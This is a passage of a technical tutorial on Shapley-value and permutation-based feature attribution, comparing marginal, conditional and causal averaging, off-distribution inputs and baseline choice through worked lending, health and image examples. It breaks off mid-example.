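Even a lender that could run every method would have to decide whether its attribution scores should describe what the model does with each input or how much each input reveals about the output. The difference is easiest to see when the model ignores a feature.

Suppose the lender simplifies its model to 10·x1, so that only income counts. The population is the same as before, with income and home ownership agreeing in 80% of cases, and our applicant has both. The model outputs 10 for her and 5 on average, which leaves 5 points to divide between the two features.

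| What is known | Marginal averaging | Conditional averaging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 5 | 5 |
| high income | 10 | 10 |
| owns a home | 5 | 8 |
| both features | 10 | 10 |

Only the third row differs, because 80% of home owners have a high income, compared with half of the population. The Shapley values are

Marginal: φ1 = ½ (10 − 5) + ½ (10 − 5) = 5 and φ2 = ½ (5 − 5) + ½ (10 − 10) = 0

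Conditional: φ1 = ½ (10 − 5) + ½ (10 − 8) = 3.5 and φ2 = ½ (8 − 5) + ½ (10 − 10) = 1.5

Home ownership gets 1.5 points of credit, the average of what it adds in the two possible orders. When it comes before income, it raises the expected output from 5 to 8, because owning a home suggests a high income. It adds nothing in the other order, where the income is already known.

If x2 is an exact copy of x1, as in the earlier population where applicants had both advantages or neither, whichever feature comes first gets all 5 conditional points. The conditional scores are then 2.5 each, while the marginal scores stay at 5 and 0.

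### Credit as an error

Sundararajan and Najmi consider it a mistake to credit an unused feature. They imagine a fairness review that requires a model to ignore a feature. The model does ignore it, but its conditional score is well above zero, so the reviewers wrongly conclude that the model is sensitive to it. In their diabetes model, all seven unused features received conditional credit.

An unused feature can get a lot of credit even if it is usually uninformative. In one of their examples, the model is y² and ignores x. Almost every case has x = 1 and y = 1 or 2, but one very rare case has x = 5 and y = 5. The model's output for that case is 25, compared with an average of about 2.5. Knowing that x = 5 is enough to identify the case, so conditional averaging gives x half of the 22.5-point difference.

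Conditional credit can also have the wrong sign when the model does use the feature. For example, a model might compute 100·x + y, with three equally common cases, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1). In the case (1,0), y scores about 16. In (1,1), where y and the output are both one point higher, y scores about −8. This happens because y is 0 only when x is 1, which adds 100 points, so knowing that y is 0 raises the expected output. Someone who read these scores as effects would conclude that raising y lowers the output.

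Janzing and colleagues agree, for the causal reasons given earlier. In their example, the second feature is an exact copy of the first, and they consider any nonzero score for it wrong.

### Credit as a sign of a proxy

The same 1.5 points look more useful if x2 is a protected trait, such as membership of an ethnic group. The lender's model never uses the trait, yet applicants who have it average 8 points and the others average 2. Marginal averaging gives the trait a score of zero for everyone. Conditional averaging gives it 1.5 for each applicant who has it and −1.5 for each who doesn't, so an auditor can see that income is acting as a proxy for the trait.

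This concern has a precedent in redlining, in which US lenders once refused loans in certain neighbourhoods and so excluded Black borrowers without asking about race. Frye and colleagues want scores that a developer can't change by rewriting the model. For Covert and colleagues, v(S) can represent the information that the known features give about the output, and home ownership gives some of that information.

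Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, show the effect on health-survey data from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Marginal averaging gave body mass index a score of zero. With conditional averaging, including it among the features to be scored gave it credit and reduced the other features' scores. They suggest using conditional averaging to find out whether a model depends implicitly on a sensitive feature that its developers excluded.

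They also point out other ways to find proxies, such as checking correlations. In our example, the average outputs of the two groups differ by 6 points. The conditional scores differ by only 3, because the Shapley value splits the shared information between the trait and income. Comparing averages is easier to explain and would usually be the better first check.

TreeSHAP's path-dependent mode would give the protected trait an attribution of zero and so miss the proxy, because trees contain no information about a feature they never split on.

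### The objection that both readings mislead

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, by Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, calls the choice between marginal and conditional averaging a catch-22. Marginal averaging runs the model on unrealistic inputs. Conditional averaging requires a model of how all the features are related, and its scores depend on which features the analyst includes.

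Duplicate features cause the second problem, as they did with retraining. Suppose the lender's data include another column that always matches the protected trait and that the model also ignores. The trait's conditional score falls from 1.5 to 1, the new column also gets 1, and income drops from 3.5 to 3. With k matching columns, including the trait itself, each scores 3/(k + 1). With nine, each scores 0.3, and an auditor might overlook them all. Two auditors could therefore report different scores for the same model and trait because one left out a redundant column. Scoring the matching columns as a single feature restores the score of 1.5, but real proxies rarely match exactly, and someone has to decide which ones to group.

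Kumar and colleagues also raise objections that apply even when the features are independent and the two kinds of averaging agree. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero. For the values 1 and 10, the output is 10 and each feature gets a credit of 5, even though one value is ten times as large. The equal split seems defensible, since replacing either value with its average would make the product zero.

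The example about advice is harder to answer. A model with one feature gives the output 2 − (x − 1)², and x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average output is 0. A person with x = 1 has an output of 2, and therefore a score of 2. Her output is already at its peak, so any change in x would lower it, but she might reasonably infer from her score that a higher x would be better still. The score compares her output with the average and doesn't show how changing x would affect it.

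They also cite research on users. Kaur and colleagues found that many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it when judging whether a model was ready to deploy. Weerts and colleagues found no evidence that SHAP helped people tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. Both findings concern how people use the scores, and choosing the right kind of averaging wouldn't necessarily improve that use.

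### Letting the use decide

Chen and colleagues replied that each definition suits a different purpose, so having two is not a flaw. They called marginal scores "true to the model" and conditional scores "true to the data", and tested their claim on one application for each purpose.

The first used loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and a logistic regression trained to predict default. Each applicant's features were ranked by one set of scores or the other, and up to ten were set to their averages in that order. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking.

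No ranking could have done better than the one based on marginal scores. The log odds in a logistic regression are a linear function of the features, so a feature's marginal score is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its average. The test confirms that marginal scores measure the effect of editing the model's inputs. It is weaker evidence about what applicants should do, since the features included age, which they cannot change.

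The second application was a search for genes that affect how leukaemia patients respond to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes, chose 40 at random to be the causes, and simulated each patient's response as the sum of those 40 plus noise. They fitted a lasso regression and ranked the genes by their average absolute scores. The conditional ranking included more of the true causes at every point in the list.

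This is partly because the lasso tends to keep one of several correlated genes and drop the rest, and a dropped gene may be the real cause. A dropped gene has a marginal score of zero, but conditional averaging gives it some of the credit of the gene that replaced it. Chen and colleagues got a similar improvement by keeping marginal scores and switching to an elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. That took seconds, while the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop.

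The choice can also matter a lot on real models. Xu, Chau and Burden (2025), in *From Abstract to Actionable*, explained a model's predicted price for a house of 1,360 square feet. Marginal averaging attributed a $97,000 reduction in price to the house's size, while conditional averaging attributed a $316,000 reduction to it. Small houses probably tend to have other features that lower the price, and conditional averaging would attribute some of their effect to size. Some of the gap may be estimation error, though, because the marginal scores changed considerably when Xu and colleagues replaced the full background data with a summary of it.

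Sarpong and Commey call the question of which method is correct "usually ill-posed", because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is true in the abstract, but an analyst with a particular use in mind can often rule out one of the answers.

### Causal Shapley values

Neither kind of averaging distinguishes a feature that brings about a high income from one that merely accompanies it. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed to make this distinction with the value function

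v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

Janzing and colleagues use the same formula, but they apply the "do" to the numbers entered into the program, so changing one leaves the others unchanged. Heskes and colleagues apply it to the applicant's real circumstances, so if she acquired a home, anything that depended on owning one would change as well.

For the model 10·x1, the scores then depend on why income and home ownership go together:

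| Reason the features are related | Value of knowing only home ownership | Income | Home ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High earners buy homes | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Family wealth leads to both | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Owning a home raises income | 8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Each one raises the other | 8 | 3.5 | 1.5 |

In the first two rows, giving someone a home wouldn't change her income, so the causal scores match the marginal ones. In the last two rows it would, so the causal scores match the conditional ones. An unused feature can therefore receive credit, but only if it influences a feature that the model uses. The method can also separate direct from indirect effects. In the last two rows, all of home ownership's 1.5 points are indirect and all of income's 3.5 points are direct.

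Heskes and colleagues tried this on a model that predicted daily bike rentals in Washington, D.C. They compared a day in October with one in December. The model predicted about 6,200 rentals for each, and both days were about 13°C, which is cool for October and warm for December. The marginal scores were almost the same for both days and gave credit mainly to temperature. The causal scores divided the credit between temperature and season and differed between the two days, which Heskes and colleagues consider closer to how people explain things.

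An earlier method, asymmetric Shapley values, uses conditional averaging but counts only the orders in which causes come before their effects. If owning a home raises income, home ownership gets 3 points and income gets 2. However, the scores can change when the analyst adds a causal link that has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent coin flips is heads. When the output is 1, each coin normally scores ¼. If the analyst declares that the first coin influences the second with zero strength, the scores become 0 and ½.

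The main difficulty with causal Shapley values is the knowledge they require. All four explanations in the table are compatible with the same data, so the lender can't determine from the population shares which row applies. A complete causal model is seldom available, and even with one, some effects can't be calculated from observations. Heskes and colleagues therefore require only that the analyst sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and decide for each group whether its features share a hidden cause or influence one another. Most people would accept putting the date before the weather in the bike example, but the order of income, education and home ownership is less obvious, and two analysts who disagreed about it would report different scores.

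They also left the question of whether causal scores help people in practice for future user studies. Bucur (2025), a co-author of the method, still argues for causal explanations in the talk *A Causal Perspective on Shapley Values*, partly on the grounds that people naturally reason about causes.

### A warning about scientific discovery

The gene experiment suggests that scientists should use conditional scores. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how this can go wrong. In their example, a doctor measures a patient's blood glucose to test for diabetes, but the patient has eaten breakfast. The reading is

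glucose = 85 + 0.4·(grams of carbohydrate) + 40 (if diabetic) + noise

Breakfast is unrelated to having diabetes. But a glucose reading of 125 is typical both for a healthy person who has just eaten 100 grams of carbohydrate and for a diabetic who has eaten none. Once we know the reading, a big breakfast makes diabetes less likely because it explains the high glucose. Carbohydrate therefore gets conditional scores that make it look protective. Marginal averaging wouldn't prevent this, because a good model uses the breakfast entry to correct the reading.

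Scoring each feature by itself gives breakfast a score of zero, but it misses features that matter only in combination, like the two coins. (Martin and Haufe illustrate this with the product of two coin flips, but each of those coins is informative alone.) Their solution keeps the combinations and changes how the other features enter:

E[Y | Xj, do(X_S)] − E[Y | do(X_S)]

Here Y is the outcome, Xj is the feature being scored, and S contains the other known features. The analyst observes Xj but imagines setting the features in S by hand. If someone set a patient's glucose to 125, the reading would give no information about diabetes, and neither would breakfast, so breakfast scores zero. Glucose keeps its credit because it is observed when it is scored, and an observed reading is informative.

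The two results are compatible because the causal structures differ. In the gene simulation, the genes caused the outcome, whereas glucose is an effect of the outcome. Conditioning on an effect makes its separate causes look related. A scientist can't tell from the scores which situation she is in. Martin and Haufe's method requires a known causal diagram with no hidden common causes. They tested it on synthetic data and one real dataset, so it's too early to say how well it works when the diagram is partly wrong.

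### Which reading suits which use

Freiesleben observes in a dissertation on explainable AI that explanations can describe either the model or the phenomenon it models. Debugging requires an explanation of the model. If the lender's outputs look wrong and the model is 10·x1, an engineer should check the income column. A score of 1.5 for home ownership would lead her to check a column that can't be causing the problem, so marginal averaging or a baseline is the better choice.

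Auditors often need both readings. To find out whether the model uses a protected trait directly, they need a method that gives unused features zero. A zero is no evidence about whether outcomes differ by trait through a proxy. To check that, they need conditional scores or a comparison of group averages, both of which require the trait to be in their data even if the model never receives it.

Scientists looking for promising genes or risk factors can use conditional scores, or retraining, which gives the same values when the models are ideal. A high score is only a reason to investigate, because without causal knowledge the feature could be a proxy or an effect, like the glucose reading.

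Advice to the person affected is the hardest case. Suppose an applicant has a low income and no home, and her output under 10·x1 is zero. Her conditional scores are −3.5 for income and −1.5 for home ownership. If she read them as advice, she might buy a home, but her output would stay at zero unless owning one raised her income. The marginal scores of −5 and 0 correctly point to income, but they describe changes to the form, and a real change in one feature can affect others. Causal scores allow for this if the causal assumptions are right, but they are still averages over orders and needn't match the result of any single change. Running the model on the change she is considering, along with whatever else it would affect, would be safer.

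*Explainable AI needs formal notions* (2024) goes further, arguing that existing attribution methods don't serve such purposes at all. In one example, an intensive care unit uses scores from a mortality model to choose treatments. The doctors want to improve the patient's chances of survival, and lowering the model's prediction doesn't help if those chances stay the same. Averaging over the model's inputs can't establish that a drug works, so the unit would need evidence about the drug itself.

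## Whether scores from unrealistic inputs can be trusted

Marginal averaging gives unused features a score of zero because it runs the deployed model on altered inputs, but some of those inputs could never occur. Suppose a dataset includes a man who is 190 cm tall and a child who weighs 20 kg. Replacing the man's weight with the child's creates an input for a person who is 190 cm tall and weighs 20 kg. The model still produces an output, but nothing in its training data constrained that output. Inputs unlike any in the training data are called off-distribution.

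Substitution also uses rare inputs more often than they occur. In the lending example, only 10% of applicants have a high income and no home, but marginal averaging gives that combination half the weight when computing v({1}), because half of all applicants have no home.

### Models that differ only on impossible cases

Take the earlier population in which half the applicants have both advantages and half have neither. A model that fits these people perfectly outputs 10 for (1,1) and 0 for (0,0). Its output for a high earner without a home could be any number c, and its output for a low earner with a home could be any number e. Marginal averaging uses both numbers to explain our applicant:

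v(∅) = ½·10 + ½·0 = 5

v({1}) = ½·10 + ½·c = 5 + c/2

v({2}) = ½·10 + ½·e = 5 + e/2

v({1,2}) = 10

φ1 = ½ (c/2) + ½ (5 − e/2) = 2.5 + (c − e)/4

φ2 = ½ (e/2) + ½ (5 − c/2) = 2.5 − (c − e)/4

The scores depend on c − e, which the data leave completely open. Here are three models that all fit the real applicants perfectly:

| Model | c | e | Income | Home ownership |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
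| 6·x1 + 4·x1·x2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| 10·x2 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 10·x1·x2 + 50·x1·(1 − x2) | 50 | 0 | 15 | −10 |

Under the third model, home ownership gets a score of −10, even though every real home owner receives 10 points and everyone else receives nothing. The scores still add up to 5, so checking the total wouldn't expose the problem. Conditional averaging never uses c or e and gives each feature 2.5 under all three models.

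Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, worked out how far apart two models' values can be. Let D be the largest difference between the models on real cases, B the largest size of any output, and Q the probability that a filled-in input is realistic. Then

|v(S) − v′(S)| ≤ Q·D + (1 − Q)·2B

On realistic inputs, the two models differ by at most D. On unrealistic inputs, they could differ by 2B, because one could output B and the other −B. For the first two models in the table, D is 0 and B is 10. When only income is known, Q is one half, so their values for v({1}) could differ by up to 10, though they actually differ by 3. With conditional averaging, Q is 1, so the values can differ by at most D, which is 0 here.

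Scores that rely on unrealistic inputs can also be manipulated. Slack and co-authors showed in 2020 that changing a model's outputs only on such inputs can distort its SHAP and LIME scores.

### Shuffling one column

Ordinary training also leaves c and e largely to chance. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, studied the consequences for permutation importance, a popular measure that shuffles one column of the data and records how much the model's error rises. Shuffling gives each case another case's value for that feature, as in marginal averaging with one feature missing.

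They simulated an outcome that depends on ten features:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5 + 0·x6 + 0.5·x7 + 0.8·x8 + 1.2·x9 + 1.5·x10 + noise

Every feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so permutation importance applied to the true formula ranks the features by coefficient. Hooker and colleagues trained random forests, small neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 cases at a time. When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model.

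Once x1 and x2 had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and the networks ranked them above x3, x4 and x5, which have the same coefficient, and often above x9, which has a larger one. The linear regressions still gave the right order. In a variant where x1 and x2 had coefficients of 0.8, more data reduced the error, but when the correlation was strong, the two still ranked too high at 5,000 cases.

A smaller simulation shows why forests can overrate an irrelevant feature. The outcome is x1 plus noise, and x2 has no effect but is strongly correlated with x1. A decision tree predicts the average outcome of the training cases in the same leaf. Suppose shuffling x2 assigns a value of 0.1 to a case with x1 = 0.9. No training cases are nearby, so the leaf's training cases must come from farther away. In some trees they have high values of both features, and in others they have low values of both. If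 half the trees predicted about 0.9 and half about 0.1, the forest would predict about 0.5. Shuffling x2 would then have changed the prediction a lot, making x2 look important.

Neural networks have a different problem. Hooker and colleagues trained 100 of them on data from this simulation and found that their predictions varied much more away from the data than near it. This variation also makes shuffling look more harmful.

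### The refit that Hooker and colleagues recommend

Their title says that variable importance "Requires at least One More Model". The procedure they prefer, condition-and-relearn, can use two:

1. Draw new values for the feature from its distribution given the other features. This usually requires a model of how the features are related.
2. Fit a new predictor to the data, with the drawn values in place of the real ones.
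3. Measure how much worse it predicts than the original.

The drawn values keep the feature's relationship with the other features but carry no further information about the outcome. The new predictor is also never tested far from its training data.

Shuffling the column and then refitting is simpler, and it gave similar rankings in the simulation. But it can fail as a statistical test. Hooker and colleagues added noise features that were correlated with the real ones but added no information about the outcome. A test with an intended false positive rate of 5% flagged these features far more often in many settings when it used shuffled values. When it used draws from the true conditional distribution, the rate was close to 5%.

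None of these procedures ranks the inputs in the order of their coefficients. When x1 and x2 are correlated, a refitted model can use one in place of the other, so refitting ranks them below x3, x4 and x5. Hooker and colleagues accept this as a different definition of importance. They object to shuffling because forests and networks give scores that differ from the ones the true formula would get under the same definition, so their objection doesn't depend on the coefficients being the right answer.

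In data on hourly bike rentals, temperature ranked high in importance when its values were shuffled and the original forest was kept, but quite low when the forest was refitted. Someone using the first ranking to select features might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

### Impossible predictions from an accurate model

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation. Shuffling again overstated the importance of correlated features in random forests, but the scores from their neural networks stayed close to those for independent features. So the size of the problem depends on the model, and an analyst can't predict it from the correlations alone.

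They also explained a linear regression with interaction terms, trained on Boston house prices, which accounted for about 92% of the variance in test prices. For one entry with a predicted price of 6 (in thousands of dollars), SHAP gave the tax rate a score of 448. The average price is about 22.5, so all the scores should add up to roughly −16.5, which means the other features' scores had to total about −465. Some of the filled-in inputs used to compute these scores had predicted prices near −1,000.

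Permutation importance had the same problem. Shuffling a feature that describes residential zoning raised the regression's squared error by about 220, while predicting the average price for every house would give an error of only 84. When Borgonovo and colleagues restricted the shuffling to plausible values, the increase fell to 0.72. Part of this drop is expected, because restricted shuffling measures only what a feature adds to the others. But shuffling one column shouldn't make an accurate model much worse than guessing the average unless the model is extrapolating.

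The random forest's scores changed much less. A forest's prediction is an average of outcomes from the training data, so it can't fall outside their range, while a prediction from a regression that multiplies features together can. The simulations show that the forest's scores can still be wrong, and the errors are harder to notice because the predictions behind them look like ordinary prices.

An easy check is to compare a model's outputs on filled-in inputs with its outputs on real ones. This would have caught the predictions of −1,000, but it is much less useful for forests.

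### Blacked-out pixels

The problem is worse for images, because an analyst may remove hundreds of pixels at once and usually paints over them in a single colour. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied the effect on ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, by blacking out 16-by-16-pixel patches.

Blacking out half of each image at random shifted the network's predictions towards a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The network was apparently responding to the pattern of black squares, which looks a bit like a crossword, instead of the visible parts of the image. Jain and colleagues call this missingness bias.

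Removing the least relevant patches first also changed the predictions quickly, so the loss of important content doesn't explain the result. Once a quarter of the image was black, the new predictions were largely unrelated to the original ones.

A convolutional network slides filters across a complete grid of pixels, so the image can't have a hole in it. A vision transformer divides the image into patches and turns each one into a token, a list of numbers that includes the patch's position. Its attention layers can combine any number of tokens, so we can remove a patch by leaving out its token, without choosing a colour to replace it.

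Jain and colleagues removed parts of the images given to ViT-S, a transformer similar in size to the ResNet. Its predictions stayed spread across the classes, and it often kept its original answer even when large parts of the image were missing. When the answer did change, it usually changed to something related. In one example, the ResNet called a partly hidden flatworm a jigsaw puzzle, while the transformer's nearest mistake was to call it a sea slug.

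The bias also affected explanations. Jain and colleagues computed LIME scores using eight fill colours and compared the top features for each pair of colours. The ResNet's explanations agreed barely more than random ones would. The transformer's always agreed, but only because dropping a token involves no fill colour, so their agreement doesn't prove they were right.

Some of the transformer's advantage may come from its architecture. Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which vision transformers kept their accuracy better than convolutional networks when large regions of the image were covered. A transformer trained only on complete images has never been given a partial set of tokens, so dropping tokens is still strictly off-distribution, but it seems to do much less damage.

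Convolutional networks can be trained to handle missing patches better. After Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet with half of the patches blacked out at random, its predictions changed less readily. This resembles the method described earlier of hiding random features during training, and it also can't explain a network already in use.

### Deleting, masking and replacing words

Language models accept sentences of any length, so Jain and colleagues consider words easy to remove. The model can certainly run on the shorter sentence. But that sentence has a meaning of its own, as we can see by removing words from "The food was not good":

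| Method | Without "not" | Without "good" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete | The food was good | The food was not |
| Mask | The food was ___ good | The food was not ___ |
| Replace with a random word | The food was Tuesday good | The food was not Tuesday |
| Replace with a likely word | The food was very good | The food was not cheap |

Deleting "not" gives a normal sentence with the opposite meaning, which is a useful comparison for seeing what "not" does, while deleting "good" leaves a fragment. Deleting a word from the middle of a sentence also moves the later words forward, as deleting "not" moves "good", so the model's output may change for reasons unrelated to the missing word.

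Masking keeps the other words in place. It suits models such as BERT, which were trained to predict hidden words from sentences containing blanks. However, only a small share of the words in each training sentence were hidden, and Shapley values also need sentences with nearly everything masked. Models in the GPT family were trained to predict the next word and normally have no blank symbol, so the analyst has to pick another symbol, which may never have been used that way in training.

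Marginal averaging replaces words at random, which often produces nonsense. Conditional averaging uses likely replacements, which a second language model can supply. These keep the sentence fluent, but they can bring back the information that the analyst meant to remove. In "The food was cold and not good", most of the likely replacements for "good" are also compliments, so the sentence remains a complaint.

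*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, 2026) tested deletion on film reviews by measuring whether GPT-2 Small, an early GPT model, favoured "wonderful" or "awful" as the next word. Deleting the only emotional word in a sentence moved this preference in the expected direction 77% of the time, and adding an emotional clause to a neutral sentence did so 70% of the time. So removing a word doesn't reliably have the effect we expect, even when we know what the word contributes.

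They also checked whether attribution scores could identify the internal features that each edit had changed. The scores did this fairly well for added clauses, with an AUC of 0.79, but hardly better than chance for deleted words, at 0.52, possibly because a deleted word's features are no longer active and there is little left to score.

The same choice arises for units inside a network, which researchers switch off by setting them to zero, to their average or to their value on another input. A unit may rarely be zero, and it may never take its average value. For example, a unit that is 0 for nine sentences in ten and 10 for the other has an average of 1. A value from another input is one the unit has taken, but it may not fit with the current values of the other units. Xie and Al-Moubayed set units to zero, which is reasonable because their units came from a sparse autoencoder, a network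 that re-expresses a layer's activity as thousands of mostly inactive features. However, their SHAP scores used a background sample of 100 sentences. With a linear classifier, an inactive feature's score is therefore its weight times the gap between zero and its average in that sample, even though setting the feature to zero changes nothing. This mismatch could explain some of the disagreement they found between attribution scores and measured effects. The scores were also for a small classifier trained on the features, while the effects were measured on GPT-2 itself.

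### Unusual inputs after deployment

Some researchers reply that a model's behaviour on unusual inputs is part of the model, which fits Janzing and colleagues' view of the model as a program. Hooker and colleagues also allow for this view. They aim to learn about the relationship behind the data, and they distinguish this from a "model audit", which takes the fitted model as given and summarises what it does. If a forest responds to x2 away from the data, an audit should arguably report it.

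Unusual inputs also turn up in practice. If a nurse misses a digit and enters 120 kg as 20 kg, a dosing model will receive a patient who is 190 cm tall and weighs 20 kg. Or suppose the lender expands into a city where many high earners rent. They would get 6 points from the first model in the table above, none from the second and 50 from the third. Conditional scores computed on the old population are the same for all three models, so the lender couldn't use them to anticipate this difference.

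This is a good reason to study how models behave away from their training data, but attribution scores are a clumsy way to do it. Shuffling creates every combination of values, including many that no typing error or new market would produce, and the score averages their effects with those of ordinary inputs. The lender would learn that the model overpays high earners who rent by running it on one such applicant, but not from a score of 15 for income.

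The reply also doesn't help scientists who use a model to learn about the world. If x2 looks important only because a forest had no data to learn from, the score correctly describes the forest but is misleading about x2.

### What conditional averaging costs instead

Conditional averaging avoids these inputs in principle, but Lin and colleagues show that it can make scores more sensitive to small changes in the explained input. Let L be the fastest rate at which the model's output can change as its inputs change. With a baseline or marginal averaging, v(S) can't change faster than L either, because the replacement values stay the same. With conditional averaging, the replacements change too, and the limit becomes

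L + 2BM

B is again the largest size of any output, and M limits how fast the distribution of the missing features changes as the known ones change. For example, typical incomes fall sharply around retirement, so the value of knowing only that someone is 66 could be quite different from the value of knowing only that she is 64, even if the model treats the two ages almost alike.

For Gaussian features, Lin and colleagues give a formula for M. With two features of variance 1 and correlation ρ, it becomes

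M = ½ √[ 2ρ / (1 − ρ²) ]

This is zero for independent features, about 1.05 for a correlation of 0.8 and about 5 for a correlation of 0.99. If L and B are both 1, the limit on the rate of change in these three cases is 1, about 3.1 and about 11. Conditional averaging may therefore be least stable when features are strongly related, which is also when marginal averaging creates the most unrealistic inputs.

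These are worst-case limits, and Lin and colleagues say they are often far too pessimistic. A sudden change in a conditional score may also reflect a real change in what can be inferred from the known features, rather than a mistake. But a lender might struggle to explain why two nearly identical applicants received quite different scores.

Their main comparison assumes that the analyst can calculate conditional averages exactly. In practice, estimators make errors, and the surrogate model in the census experiment occasionally made large ones. Estimators can also reintroduce unrealistic inputs. One method predicts a feature from the others and then adds a shuffled prediction error. Borgonovo and colleagues tried this on two features between 0 and 1 with a correlation of 0.95, and some of the new points still fell outside the range of the data. Converting the features to a normal scale first,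 as the copula method does, solved the problem in that example, but it is guaranteed to work only under the same Gaussian assumption.

An imperfect estimator can still be a large improvement. If two classifiers output probabilities and agree on every real case, v(S) can differ between them by at most 0.05 when 5% of the filled-in inputs are unrealistic, and by up to 0.5 when half are. This limit applies only to methods that draw missing values and run the original model on them. A surrogate never runs the original model on mixed inputs, but its own predictions can be wrong for some subsets of features, and a wrong prediction between 0 and 1 looks as plausible as a right one.

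## Why a different baseline gives different scores

Using a single baseline avoids estimating how features are related, but the scores then depend on the baseline the analyst picks. A different baseline can reverse the ranking of two features or turn a positive score negative, even when the model and the input being explained stay the same.

### A new baseline changes the total

Baseline scores add up to f(x) − f(b), so moving b changes the amount they have to divide. For example, let the baseline be (1,0), a high earner without a home. Then

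v(∅) = f(1,0) = 6

v({1}) = f(1,0) = 6

v({2}) = f(1,1) = 10

v({1,2}) = f(1,1) = 10

φ1 = ½ (6 − 6) + ½ (10 − 10) = 0

φ2 = ½ (10 − 6) + ½ (10 − 6) = 4

With the earlier baseline of (0,0), income had four times the score of home ownership. Now home ownership gets everything. The same calculation for each kind of applicant gives:

| Baseline | Its output | Income | Home ownership | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
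| (0,0): low income, no home | 0 | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| (1,0): high income, no home | 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| (0,1): low income, owns a home | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| (1,1): high income, owns a home | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row correctly compares the applicant with a different person. She scores higher than a high earner without a home only because she owns one, and higher than a low-earning homeowner only because of her income. She scores the same as someone exactly like herself, so there is no difference to explain.

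The first and third rows have the same total but different scores, so checking the total won't reveal that someone has changed the baseline.

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, describe a real case from climate science. In 2023, Mamalakis and co-authors explained a network that estimates the global average temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. They used three baselines for the same year, 2022:

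- With a map of zeros, the scores explained why the network predicted 15.4°C instead of 0°C. They were spread broadly over the tropics and subtropics.
- With the average map for 1850–1880, the scores explained why 2022 was warmer than the pre-industrial period. They were concentrated on land and the midlatitude oceans.
- With a map for 2025, the scores explained why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler. They were small everywhere.

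The first map mostly reflects how hot the tropics are, but someone who saw only that map might conclude that the tropics were responsible for global warming. Integrated gradients and a version of SHAP gave almost identical results with the same baseline, so the choice of baseline mattered much more here than the choice between those methods.

### Signs can flip even in a linear model

In a linear model, a feature's score is β(x − b), where β is its coefficient. Suppose a lender's model awards 0.2 points for each thousand dollars of income, and an applicant earns $40,000. If the baseline income is $50,000, her score is

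0.2 · (40 − 50) = −2

If it is $30,000, her score is

0.2 · (40 − 30) = +2

The baselines might be the average incomes of approved and rejected applicants. Her income is low for an approved applicant and high for a rejected one, so both scores are right. But a letter that says "your income counted against you" would be accurate only for the comparison with approved applicants.

Changing the baseline can also change the ranking of features in a linear model. Suppose the model also adds one point for each year in the current job, and the applicant has held her job for six years. With a baseline of $30,000 and five years, income scores 2 and time in the job scores 1. With a baseline of $35,000 and two years, income scores 1 and time in the job scores 4.

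Some comparisons don't depend on the baseline. An applicant earning $60,000 always scores four points more for income than one earning $40,000, because the baseline cancels out:

β(x − b) − β(x′ − b) = β(x − x′)

So if the model is linear, an analyst can safely compare different applicants' scores for the same feature, but not one applicant's scores for different features. She can also convert scores from one baseline to another without running the model, by adding β(b − b′) to each feature's score, where b is the old baseline value and b′ is the new one.

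Some methods use a baseline that the user doesn't choose. Input×Gradient multiplies each feature's value by the model's gradient with respect to that feature. In a linear model this product is βx, which is the score for a baseline of zero. The applicant earning $40,000 therefore gets 8 points for income.

Now suppose the lender standardises income before training by subtracting an average of $50,000 and dividing by a standard deviation of $10,000. The coefficient becomes 2, her standardised income is −1, and her score is −2. The model gives every applicant the same output as before, but zero now represents an average income instead of no income. Higgs and colleagues warn that users can easily overlook such a baseline.

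With images, too, two analysts could both report a "zero baseline" and have used different pictures. Many networks take images with an average colour already subtracted from each pixel. An all-zero input to such a network represents an image of that average colour, while an all-zero image before the subtraction is black.

### When features interact

In a linear model, income's score depends only on income's own baseline. This is no longer true if the features interact. For the running example, f = 6·x1 + 4·x1·x2, the Baseline Shapley score for income is

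φ1 = ½ [f(x1, b2) − f(b1, b2)] + ½ [f(x1, x2) − f(b1, x2)]

= ½ (x1 − b1)(6 + 4·b2) + ½ (x1 − b1)(6 + 4·x2)

= (x1 − b1) · [6 + 2·(x2 + b2)]

and the same steps for home ownership give

φ2 = (x2 − b2) · 2·(x1 + b1)

Integrated gradients gives the same two formulas for this model. The formula for income's score contains b2, the baseline for home ownership. If we keep income's baseline at 0 and change home ownership's from 0 to 1, income's score rises from 8 to 10. When both baselines are 0, both features differ from the applicant's, so they split the four-point bonus. Changing home ownership's baseline to 1 means the baseline applicant already owns a home, so the change in income alone earns the bonus.

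Another feature's baseline can even change a score's sign. Take the model x1·x2 with standardised features, and explain the input (1,1). With a baseline of (0,0), the first feature scores ½. With a baseline of (0,−3), it scores

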